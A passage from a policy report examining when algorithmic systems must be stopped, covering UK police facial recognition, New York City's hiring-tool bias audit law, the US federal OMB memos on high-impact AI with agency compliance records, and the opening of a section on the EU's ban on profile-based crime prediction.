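The force's public account of false alerts is less careful than its equality assessment. On its website, the force reports four false alerts in about 108,000 faces, while the assessment gives 2.59 million faces for the same 76 deployments. The force also attributes all four alerts to poor-quality images on the website, which does not fit the descriptions in the assessment. A resident would have had trouble judging from these figures whether the cameras were safe enough to restart.

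Essex Police has promised to review alerts and their outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity, but it does not routinely record the ethnic makeup of its watchlists. If Black people made up 20% of alerts, for example, nobody could tell whether the software recognizes them too often or the police put them on the list too often.

### Who could stop the software

| | Police National Database | Essex |
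|---|---|---|
| Who could act | The NPCC, with the Home Office as supplier | Essex Police |
| What they did | Raised the match threshold, then reversed it the next month | Stopped all deployments for more than six months |
| Estimated cost to the police | 10,500 fewer searches a month with a possible match | About 10 fewer arrests a month |
| Terms for resuming published in advance | No | No |
| When the public learned of the decision | More than a year later | More than six months later |
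| Match threshold afterward | Secret | 55, published |

In Essex, the police force that decided to stop using the cameras also bore the loss of arrests. At the earlier rate of 120 arrests a year, a seven-month pause would have meant about 70 fewer arrests, though officers could go back to the many other methods they had used before 2024 and probably found some of those people that way.

The NPCC's decision applied to forces across the country, which lost leads in thousands of cases at once. They could easily show what they had lost under the higher threshold. The people who would benefit from it could not argue for keeping it, because they did not know their photographs had appeared in a search. This imbalance probably explains more of the reversal than any disagreement about the science, since nobody had found a fault in the laboratory's test.

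Even a month at the higher setting gave some protection, and police could still search the database during that time. But the NPCC had not decided beforehand how many lost leads it would accept, so it had no agreed response to the complaints. Pete Fussey, a professor who has reviewed London's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Evidence that many of the lost leads were correct would have been a stronger argument, but the forces do not seem to have supplied any.

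Essex had more outside scrutiny, from two research teams, an ethics committee and an ICO audit it had agreed to. Their role was advisory, and the force made the final decision. The officer who authorizes deployments also wrote the equality assessment that supports them. Without terms for resuming, critics could not check, and the force could not prove, that it had met its own conditions.

Outside control may soon become stronger. The ICO made 107 recommendations to the five forces it audited, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police technology on November 4, 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). If the watchdog had existed in October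 2024 and the police had been required to inform it, it could have asked, before the NPCC lowered the threshold, how many of the lost matches were correct.

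## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a bias audit of some hiring software every year and publish the results, but it doesn't require them to stop using the software, however bad the results are. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software, so it offers the best available evidence of what compulsory audits achieve without a harm threshold.

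### What the law requires

The law covers software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends job applicants or people who may be promoted. The job must be at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be remote but attached to one. Software that only sorts résumés at the first stage is covered, even if a person makes the final choice. The law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

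The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this phrase in a rule reproduced with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). An employer is covered if it relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and a résumé and an interview 30% each is therefore covered, but one that weights the three equally is not, even though the same software may lead it to reject the same people.

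The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped build the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. DCWP does not approve auditors. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, then divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

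An impact ratio based on the median score can miss differences in who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is 0.43 times men's. The audit does not have to report this disparity.

Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites, including the numbers of applicants, the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. They must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use such a tool, and what characteristics it assesses, at least ten business days before using it. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have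 to provide one.

An employer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation. The city's schedule of fines starts at $375, according to Gibson Dunn's *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023).

### A poor result and no duty to stop

DCWP's rule includes a worked example of an audit, for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit." These are some of its results.

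| Group | Applicants | Scored above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Black | 32 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75.0% | 1.00 |
| White men | 20 | 35.0% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25.0% | 0.33 |

In the full example, four of the seven racial and ethnic groups and ten of the 14 combinations are below 0.8, which the four-fifths rule treats as evidence of adverse impact. An employer with these results could post them and keep using the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law does not require "any specific actions" in response to an audit. Employers still have to obey laws against discrimination, but the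 department does not enforce those laws and passes discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

Local Law 144's stop condition is based on the audit's date. An employer may not use a tool whose latest audit is more than a year old. The law also produces up to 23 numbers, but none of them can trigger a duty to stop using the tool. The Rite Aid order did impose a duty to stop, without setting a numerical threshold.

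Banning tools with any ratio below 0.8 would be a mistake, because small groups can produce such ratios by chance. Some groups in the example have only four or eight members. Even if the tool treated everyone alike and each applicant had an even chance of scoring above the median, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of the 14 combinations had a rate of at least 75%. Every other group is compared with the one that has the highest rate, so a group at exactly 50% would then have a ratio of 0.67 or lower. A sensible threshold would require the gap to be statistically significant as well as large. DCWP has set no standard for significance.

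### What an audit can hide

An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, as long as it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The employers do not have to be hiring for similar jobs, so pooling can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose one employer selects 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67, and another, hiring for a different job, selects 50% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. If equal numbers apply for each job, the pooled rates are 55% and 50%, a ratio of 0.91.

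*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in about 4.2 million applications scored by the vendor pymetrics, whose software rates people on how they play online games. Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Taken separately, 82 of the 772 jobs with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap, even after a correction for the number of tests. A vendor can therefore pass a pooled audit while its software fails the same test at about one job in ten. The data run from 2018 to 2022 and come from many countries, so they do not show that any particular New York audit was misleading.

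Missing data are another problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits that 31 organizations had published by early November 2024. In 83% of them, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants outnumbered the rest. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them, the true values of 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

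Auditors may also use test data when an employer has too few real records. One audit used randomly generated scores, so it could not show how the tool treats people.

### 155 students look for audits

Five months after enforcement began, few employers had published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for these documents as a job seeker would. They drew 391 employers at random from a list mainly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates or offered many internships. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes. The researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed, which turned up two more audits.

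| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The study cannot show that the other employers, about 95%, were breaking the law. An employer may lawfully have no audit on its website because it does not use such software, or because it has decided that its software does not count when a recruiter's opinion carries as much weight. It may also be breaking the law, having paid for an audit and kept it private or posted it where nobody could find it. An outsider cannot tell the lawful cases from the unlawful ones, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

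The sample leans toward large employers of graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouses or shops. Students could also have missed notices that employers send only to people who apply. Neither limitation affects the main point that outsiders cannot work out how many employers should have published an audit.

The audits that did appear looked favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) below 0.8. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of this difference arises because the first figure is a share of ratios and the second is a share of audits. If each ratio in a full audit had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about four audits in ten would contain at least one such ratio.

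### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. DCWP had reviewed what 32 companies had published and identified one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and identified at least 17 potential cases.

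The 17 are possible breaches of the audit law, not findings of discrimination, and more than one may come from the same company. Even so, the gap is too wide for differences of judgment to explain. According to the Comptroller, DCWP's procedures called for it to use its own enforcement workbook and consult the city's technology office, but it did neither.

DCWP otherwise waited for complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. Dissatisfied applicants may have tried to complain without reaching the agency. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

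The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because reviewing published audits cannot catch an employer that wrongly claims the law doesn't apply to it.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become more forceful. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC, the agency that obtained the Rite Aid order. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The alert advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*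 (2026) reports that Levine appeared at an October city council hearing on AI shortly after setting out a strategy that relies on enforcing existing laws.

It is too early to say whether this will change much for job applicants. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. Levine's early initiatives have also had to cover pricing, subscriptions and customer service. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it would not oblige anyone to act on them.

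The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including in hiring. The law does not cover private employers or add a threshold to Local Law 144. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself.

### Can publication do the work of a threshold?

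Supporters of disclosure can argue that a legal duty to stop is unnecessary. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit and other job seekers a reason to apply elsewhere. To avoid this, it will demand fairer software from its vendor or drop the tool. The city also does not have to set one threshold for every job and size of applicant pool.

One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the city's bias audit law. In *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*, the law firm Crowell & Moring advises employers whose audit indicates a disparate impact to consult a lawyer about continuing to use the tool. Wright and colleagues criticize the law, but think its most likely benefit is that it makes employers measure their tools and discuss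 whether they need them.

But the threat of a lawsuit also gives employers a reason not to publish their audits. An employer with a bad audit can decide that its software carries slightly too little weight in hiring decisions to be covered, and no one outside can contradict it. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, so it is unclear whether it stopped using the tool, which would mean the law worked as intended, or hid the evidence.

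Withholding an audit is attractive because the chance of being caught is small, not because the fines are low. DCWP identified only one problem among 32 companies. At $1,500 a day, an unaudited tool could cost an employer $547,500 a year, more than the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid in 2023 to settle the first federal case over discriminatory hiring software. The federal plan to withdraw the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule may make a bad ratio less risky to publish, but it would also weaken the pressure to fix the software.

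Pressure from applicants is even weaker. Students who failed to find an audit had clicked through an average of 19 pages, and none of the audits in the study explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even applicants who understood the figures would not know whether the employer's human recruiters were any fairer, because nobody has to audit them.

The criticism does not fit every employer. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found contained a low ratio, so many organizations evidently published unflattering results. This is encouraging for transparency, but the claim that publication forces change is hard to support because there is no record of what most of them did next. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. The other 12 organizations may have dropped their tools, stopped complying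 or moved the page.

Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one, and defining covered tools by what the software does rather than by how much weight an employer says it gives the score. The definition should come first, because a minimum ratio on its own would give employers with bad results another reason to declare themselves exempt.

### The effect on hiring is unknown

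No study appears to have measured whether Local Law 144 reduced disparities in hiring. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell from the published audits whether discrimination had risen or fallen, because the employers that publish audits are not a fair sample of those that use the tools. Comparing one year's audits with the next is also unreliable, because Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers reused data from the same period and few stated which version of the software they had tested.

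Researchers could answer this question with records from a vendor that serves employers in New York and in other cities. They could compare impact ratios for the same kinds of job in both places, before and after enforcement began in July 2023. Bommasani and colleagues had records of this type, but theirs stop in December 2022.

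## The US federal rule to comply or stop

The US federal rule is stricter than New York City's, which lets employers keep using a hiring tool however badly it does in an audit. If an AI system can significantly affect people's rights or safety, a federal agency must put a set of required safeguards in place by a deadline, most recently April 3, 2026, or stop using the system. The rule applies to immigration enforcement, federal prisons, veterans' hospitals and government benefits, so it covers far more systems than the stop conditions described so far. But the duty to stop usually depends on whether a safeguard is missing. Only two sentences in the current rule require an agency to stop because of poor performance or unmanageable risk.

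### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, introduced the rule under President Biden. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or memorandum M-24-10, gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to apply minimum practices to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the system until it complied, unless OMB granted a single extension of up to a year.

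On April 3, 2025, President Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought (2025), replaced that memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo kept the duty to comply or stop and most of the practices, but merged the two categories into one, called high-impact AI. It also gave agencies another 365 days to comply, so a system that should have met the standard by December 2024 now had until April 2026.

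Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, housing and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. For law enforcement, the list includes risk assessments of individuals, crime forecasts, facial recognition, vehicle tracking over time in public places, and decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Most of the police and justice tools described earlier would be presumed high-impact if a federal agency used them.

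An agency can overcome the presumption if an official finds that the system does not meet the definition. The official must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and its justification. M-24-10 was stricter. Only the chief AI officer could make this finding, after a documented risk assessment, and the officer had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

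### The safeguards and the exceptions

M-25-21 requires seven practices. M-24-10 had a version of each, usually with more attached.

| Practice | What M-25-21 requires | What M-24-10 also required |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Tests that reflect expected real-world results, and a plan to reduce risks | Test results showing that the system would deliver its benefits and that its risks were under control |
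| Impact assessment | A written account of purpose, data, costs, benefits and effects on civil rights, with an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of whoever accepts the risk | Benefits that meaningfully outweigh the risks |
| Monitoring | Tests and periodic human review, where feasible, to find harmful effects | New real-world tests at least once a year |
| Training | Periodic training for the people who operate the system | Nothing substantial |
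| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm | A review of which decisions the AI must not make without extra oversight |
| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | For rights-impacting AI, notice of adverse decisions and, where practicable, the option of a human instead |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | For rights-impacting AI, consultation with affected communities |

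M-24-10 also required a form of bias audit for rights-impacting AI. Agencies had to test in real conditions whether the system performed significantly differently across demographic groups. If they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the AI for decisions. M-25-21 contains neither the test nor that stop condition. It still directs agencies to monitor for effects that may violate civil rights law, but an agency that never compares groups could easily miss them.

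A chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system. The officer must first determine in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hamper the agency's most important work. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days.

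Pilot programs are exempt from all seven practices if the chief AI officer has certified them and they are limited in scale and duration, though the memo sets no maximum for either. When possible, people must be able to opt in and out, and the agency must still apply the practices "where practicable." M-24-10 also encouraged pilots, but as the last stage of testing and with strong safeguards. Its exemption covered tests under controlled conditions and generally did not extend to real-world use. The older approach seems wiser, since Amsterdam's welfare pilot showed that a pilot's mistakes can lead to investigations of real applicants.

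### What triggers the duty to stop

If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, M-25-21 requires the agency to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality." Nobody has to show that the system has hurt anyone. This makes the rule easy to apply, because an outsider can check whether an appeal process exists without data on thousands of cases. The rule can also stop a system before it causes harm.

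The rule's weakness is that a harmful system can have every required safeguard. None of the seven practices sets a minimum accuracy, so an agency that has tested its fraud score, written the assessment, trained its staff and opened an appeal route can meet all seven even if the score is wrong for half the people it flags. Conversely, an accurate translation tool has to stop if the agency has not finished its monitoring plan.

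Under M-25-21, when high-impact AI "is not performing at an appropriate level," the agency must have a plan to discontinue it until the agency has taken steps to comply. If "proper risk mitigation is not possible," the agency must stop using the AI. This is the closest M-25-21 comes to a harm-based stop condition, but the memo does not define an appropriate level of performance or proper mitigation. M-24-10 also set no numeric limits. It required agencies to stop "as soon as is practicable" when risks exceeded an acceptable level and mitigation did not reduce them enough. Under both memos, as under the NIST framework, the agency chooses its own harm threshold.

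The people who make that choice have reasons to keep a system running. M-25-21 makes the chief AI officer responsible for both overseeing compliance and promoting the agency's AI goals. It encourages agencies to let the officials accountable for a system's results accept its risks. The independent reviewer works for the same agency and can comment but has no veto. The memo sets no penalty for missing the deadline. According to a footnote, it also creates no rights for the public, so a person misjudged by a noncompliant system cannot use the memo to demand that the agency stop using the system.

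### What agencies did in April 2026

For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply.

| Agency | What it did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short | Did not name the systems |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | How well the safeguards work |
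| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, leaving one high-impact use | Monitoring unfinished and independent review incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | No information about appeals for two other high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
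| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact | Did not reply to FedScoop |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use | Inventory does not sort uses by risk |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update | Did not reply to FedScoop |

The Department of Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the rule made agencies act. It took about 4% of its deployed high-impact systems out of use around the deadline and completed its reporting for the rest. Those remaining systems include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory showed a system in use that the memo required the agency to stop using. FedScoop reported no case of an agency stopping a system because of measured harm.

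Some agencies were still catching up long after April. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that in September the Internal Revenue Service was using AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. If any of those unassessed uses were high-impact and beyond the pilot stage, the agency should already have stopped them.

### Reclassifying instead of complying

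FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One of the few came from the Energy Department, which waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. Agencies can usually avoid the required practices more easily by finding that a system is not high-impact, because that exempts the system from all seven, while a waiver covers only the practices it names.

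Government-wide figures give mixed evidence on how much agencies use this route. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025 and classed 12% of them as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In 2024, they reported 2,133 uses and classed roughly 16% as affecting rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The share fell, but the number of covered uses rose from about 340 to about 430. NASA lowered the share by reporting 425 uses, up from 18, mainly because it began to include research projects. Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed high-impact and then decided were not. Counting those would raise the 2025 share to 15%.

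These comparisons are rough. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that agencies report their own uses, are sometimes unsure what to include, and do not always give a system an identifier for tracking it from year to year.

Reclassification is most common where the stakes are high. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that it had determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The practice predates the Trump memo. In December 2024, the department's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, reported 39 uses that affected rights or safety and 27 that he had exempted (*AI at DHS*, 2024). New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* criticizes the department for defining the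 effects of its tools too narrowly that year.

Hysen explained some of his decisions. He exempted a tool that checks whether the photograph an applicant uploads for a work permit card is good enough to print. If it is not, the applicant can submit another, and the tool does not affect the application. That exemption is easy to defend. He also exempted surveillance towers on the border, where software distinguishes people from animals and vehicles and an agent reviews every alert. He said he would decide differently if the software predicted who was a smuggler. He still ordered the border agency to apply the safeguards to the towers because of public interest.

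In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, made the fullest official argument for reading "high-impact" narrowly. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM told agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM argued that if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review provides the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact.

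Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions. But he objected that a tool can summarize and recommend candidates, and so strongly influence who gets a job, without being subject to any of the minimum safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a "principal basis." She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

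M-25-21 partly supports both sides. It allows an agency to classify a system as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, but a footnote says AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the result. The critics' reading is more convincing for tools that score or recommend people. The Dutch probation service also maintained that its workers made their own judgments, yet some of them said OxRec's score could decide a doubtful case. OPM's argument depends on officials reviewing each case independently, which an agency could test by having some officials decide cases without seeing the AI's output. Reclassifying the Energy Department's Copilot tools, which are general office software, seems reasonable unless staff use them to make decisions about people.

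### The FBI's nine systems

The Justice Department's 2025 AI inventory, published in January 2026, has 315 entries, 114 of them high-impact. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* describes tools that predict misconduct by new prisoners and reoffending by current ones. The prison service uses the misconduct prediction to assign security levels.

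The FBI, part of the department, had nine high-impact systems. They match faces and other biometric data, verify identities, translate languages and track vehicles across locations and over time. All nine were in use, and none had a completed impact assessment, according to Hansen, a reporter for the government technology site MeriTalk. The FBI listed its monitoring and fail-safes as in progress. Other parts of the department with high-impact systems reported much the same.

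Before April 3, the memo allowed this, but the FBI had little time left to finish. It would also have depended on outside companies. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) reports that vendors had built all but one of the systems and that the bureau did not publish their names. A late 2024 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI regarded vendors' secrecy as an obstacle to adopting AI. That difficulty does not excuse the FBI under M-25-21, which tells agencies without access to a system's code to test it by submitting queries and examining the results.

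The bureau's best defense is that it treats a facial recognition result as a lead and not as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* acknowledges this policy but points out that a ranked list of candidates can still narrow an investigation, especially when other evidence is limited. British police similarly defended the face search in their national database.

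By early December 2026, there was no public indication whether the FBI had completed the assessments, obtained waivers or stopped using the nine systems. The Department of Justice has been slow to explain itself before. On its *AI Inventory* page, last updated in January 2025, officials wrote that information about how the department reduces risks "will be forthcoming." A year later, the department had published an inventory in which the FBI's assessments were unfinished.

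On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice published guidance for companies on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programs at businesses that develop or use AI, which the department now calls "super intelligence" (Department of Justice, 2026). Companies should have rigorous internal controls, detect problems quickly and fix them, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). The department has published nothing that shows whether the FBI meets that standard.

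### Homeland Security's late inventory

DHS published its updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. A partial government shutdown, which had limited the department's work for more than 50 days by FedScoop's April survey, partly excuses the delay. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution rejected that explanation because the department had known the deadline for a year. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July to the systems that previously had no information about their safeguards.

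In January, the tools with unfinished safeguards included Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by face or fingerprint. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used it since May 2025 without a completed impact assessment, a fail-safe or an appeal process. An appeal process matters more than most of the other safeguards to someone the app misidentifies during an arrest.

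By July, DHS had filled in most of the missing information. ICE moved its license plate tool, which had been in operation since September 2025, from deployed back to pilot and gave no reason. It also deleted the entries about the tool's safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress." The change was a partial halt if ICE reduced the tool to a small, temporary trial, but if officers kept using it as before, the change only removed the obligation to finish the safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because ICE has published nothing about the pilot's scale or duration. Drivers have no practical way to opt out of having their plates read.

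Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact classification from a tool that travelers use to verify their identity. It gave no justification and erased the information it had already published about the tool's safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this possibly the most troubling entry. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification for each such decision where law and policy allow. DHS did publish one for its downgrade of a database that officers search when screening visa applications. It also reclassified an airport security assistant called Answer Engine as high-impact.

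In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

### The Hurricane Score

The July inventory also listed ICE's Hurricane Score as retired. ICE had used the score since February 2019 on people under electronic monitoring in the community while their immigration cases proceed. An officer or analyst entered details of a person's case, and a statistical model trained on past cases returned a number from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning a greater estimated risk that the person would abscond. Officers considered the score when deciding whether to tighten or relax the monitoring.

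The inputs included how many times the person had violated the program's terms, how long they had been in it and whether they had a travel document, according to a letter from Hysen described by Fortune (2024). Counting violations could create a feedback loop like the one in Los Angeles, where police contacts added points. A person under stricter monitoring has more requirements to break, and each recorded violation could raise the next score. DHS has not said whether it checked for this.

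The first federal deadline did lead ICE to test the score for bias, which it had not done adequately in nearly six years of use. Hysen classed the score as rights-impacting because it was one of many factors in officers' decisions, so ICE had to bring it into compliance by December 1, 2024, or shut it down. (Under OPM's later reasoning, the score might not have been covered by the rule.) Hysen's review found that ICE was not testing it sufficiently for bias. Staff then compared scores with who had absconded and found that accuracy did not vary "meaningfully" by age, gender or nation of origin. He gives no error rates and does not say how large a gap would have counted as meaningful.

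Despite the review, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) asked DHS in a December 2024 letter to suspend or cancel its use of AI until proper guidelines were in place. The letter named the Hurricane Score and the Risk Classification Assessment, which recommends whether to detain someone. Hysen did not consider the second tool to be AI, so the duty to comply or stop did not apply to it, although a recommendation to detain can do at least as much harm as a score used for monitoring.

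### Did the deadline cause the retirements?

ICE retired the Hurricane Score sometime between January and July 2026, a period that includes the April deadline, but the score's paperwork suggests that the rule did not force the decision. In DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025, ICE had already marked the testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and training as complete. It listed a fail-safe as not applicable and said that the law, operational limits or government guidance ruled out an appeal. OMB could have challenged those two answers, though nothing public suggests that it did.

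DHS has not published a reason for the retirement. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. Cost is another possible reason. In 2024, Hysen reported that the border agency would discontinue Fivecast ONYX, a tool for searching social media, for budget reasons. That tool was one of five that had received an extension of the first deadline, so someone who knew only the dates could easily have assumed that the agency was dropping it because of the rule.

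The deadline seems to better explain why ICE retired its résumé screener. ICE began using the tool in January 2026, before finishing its testing, impact assessment, independent review or monitoring plan, and had retired it by July. But NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool at ICE sent recruits to offices without training. It is unclear whether this was the same tool, but if it was, the error may have been reason enough to retire it.

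The pattern across the department gives some support to the idea that the deadline mattered. DHS retired four uses between the two inventories, and three were high-impact, the third being a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water. About a quarter of the department's 205 active uses were high-impact in January. If the retirements had fallen on uses at random, the chance of three or more high-impact ones among the four would be

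4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. That is suggestive, but four cases are very few, and an agency may drop its riskiest tools more often for reasons unrelated to a deadline, such as lawsuits or bad publicity.

The deadline probably contributed to some of the withdrawals, most plausibly at Veterans Affairs, but the evidence does not support crediting it with the end of the Hurricane Score. DHS has not reported what officers now use instead, or how many people the score wrongly placed under stricter monitoring. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish their reasons for granting a waiver or deciding that a system is not high-impact, but not their reasons for retiring a system.

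## The European Union's ban on predicting crime from profiles

US federal agencies may use almost any AI system that has the required safeguards. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also sets conditions for most systems that can seriously affect people's rights, but it forbids a few outright. Article 5(1)(d) forbids software that predicts from a person's profile alone whether that person will commit a crime. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, whether or not anyone has measured harm from the software.

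### What "solely" means

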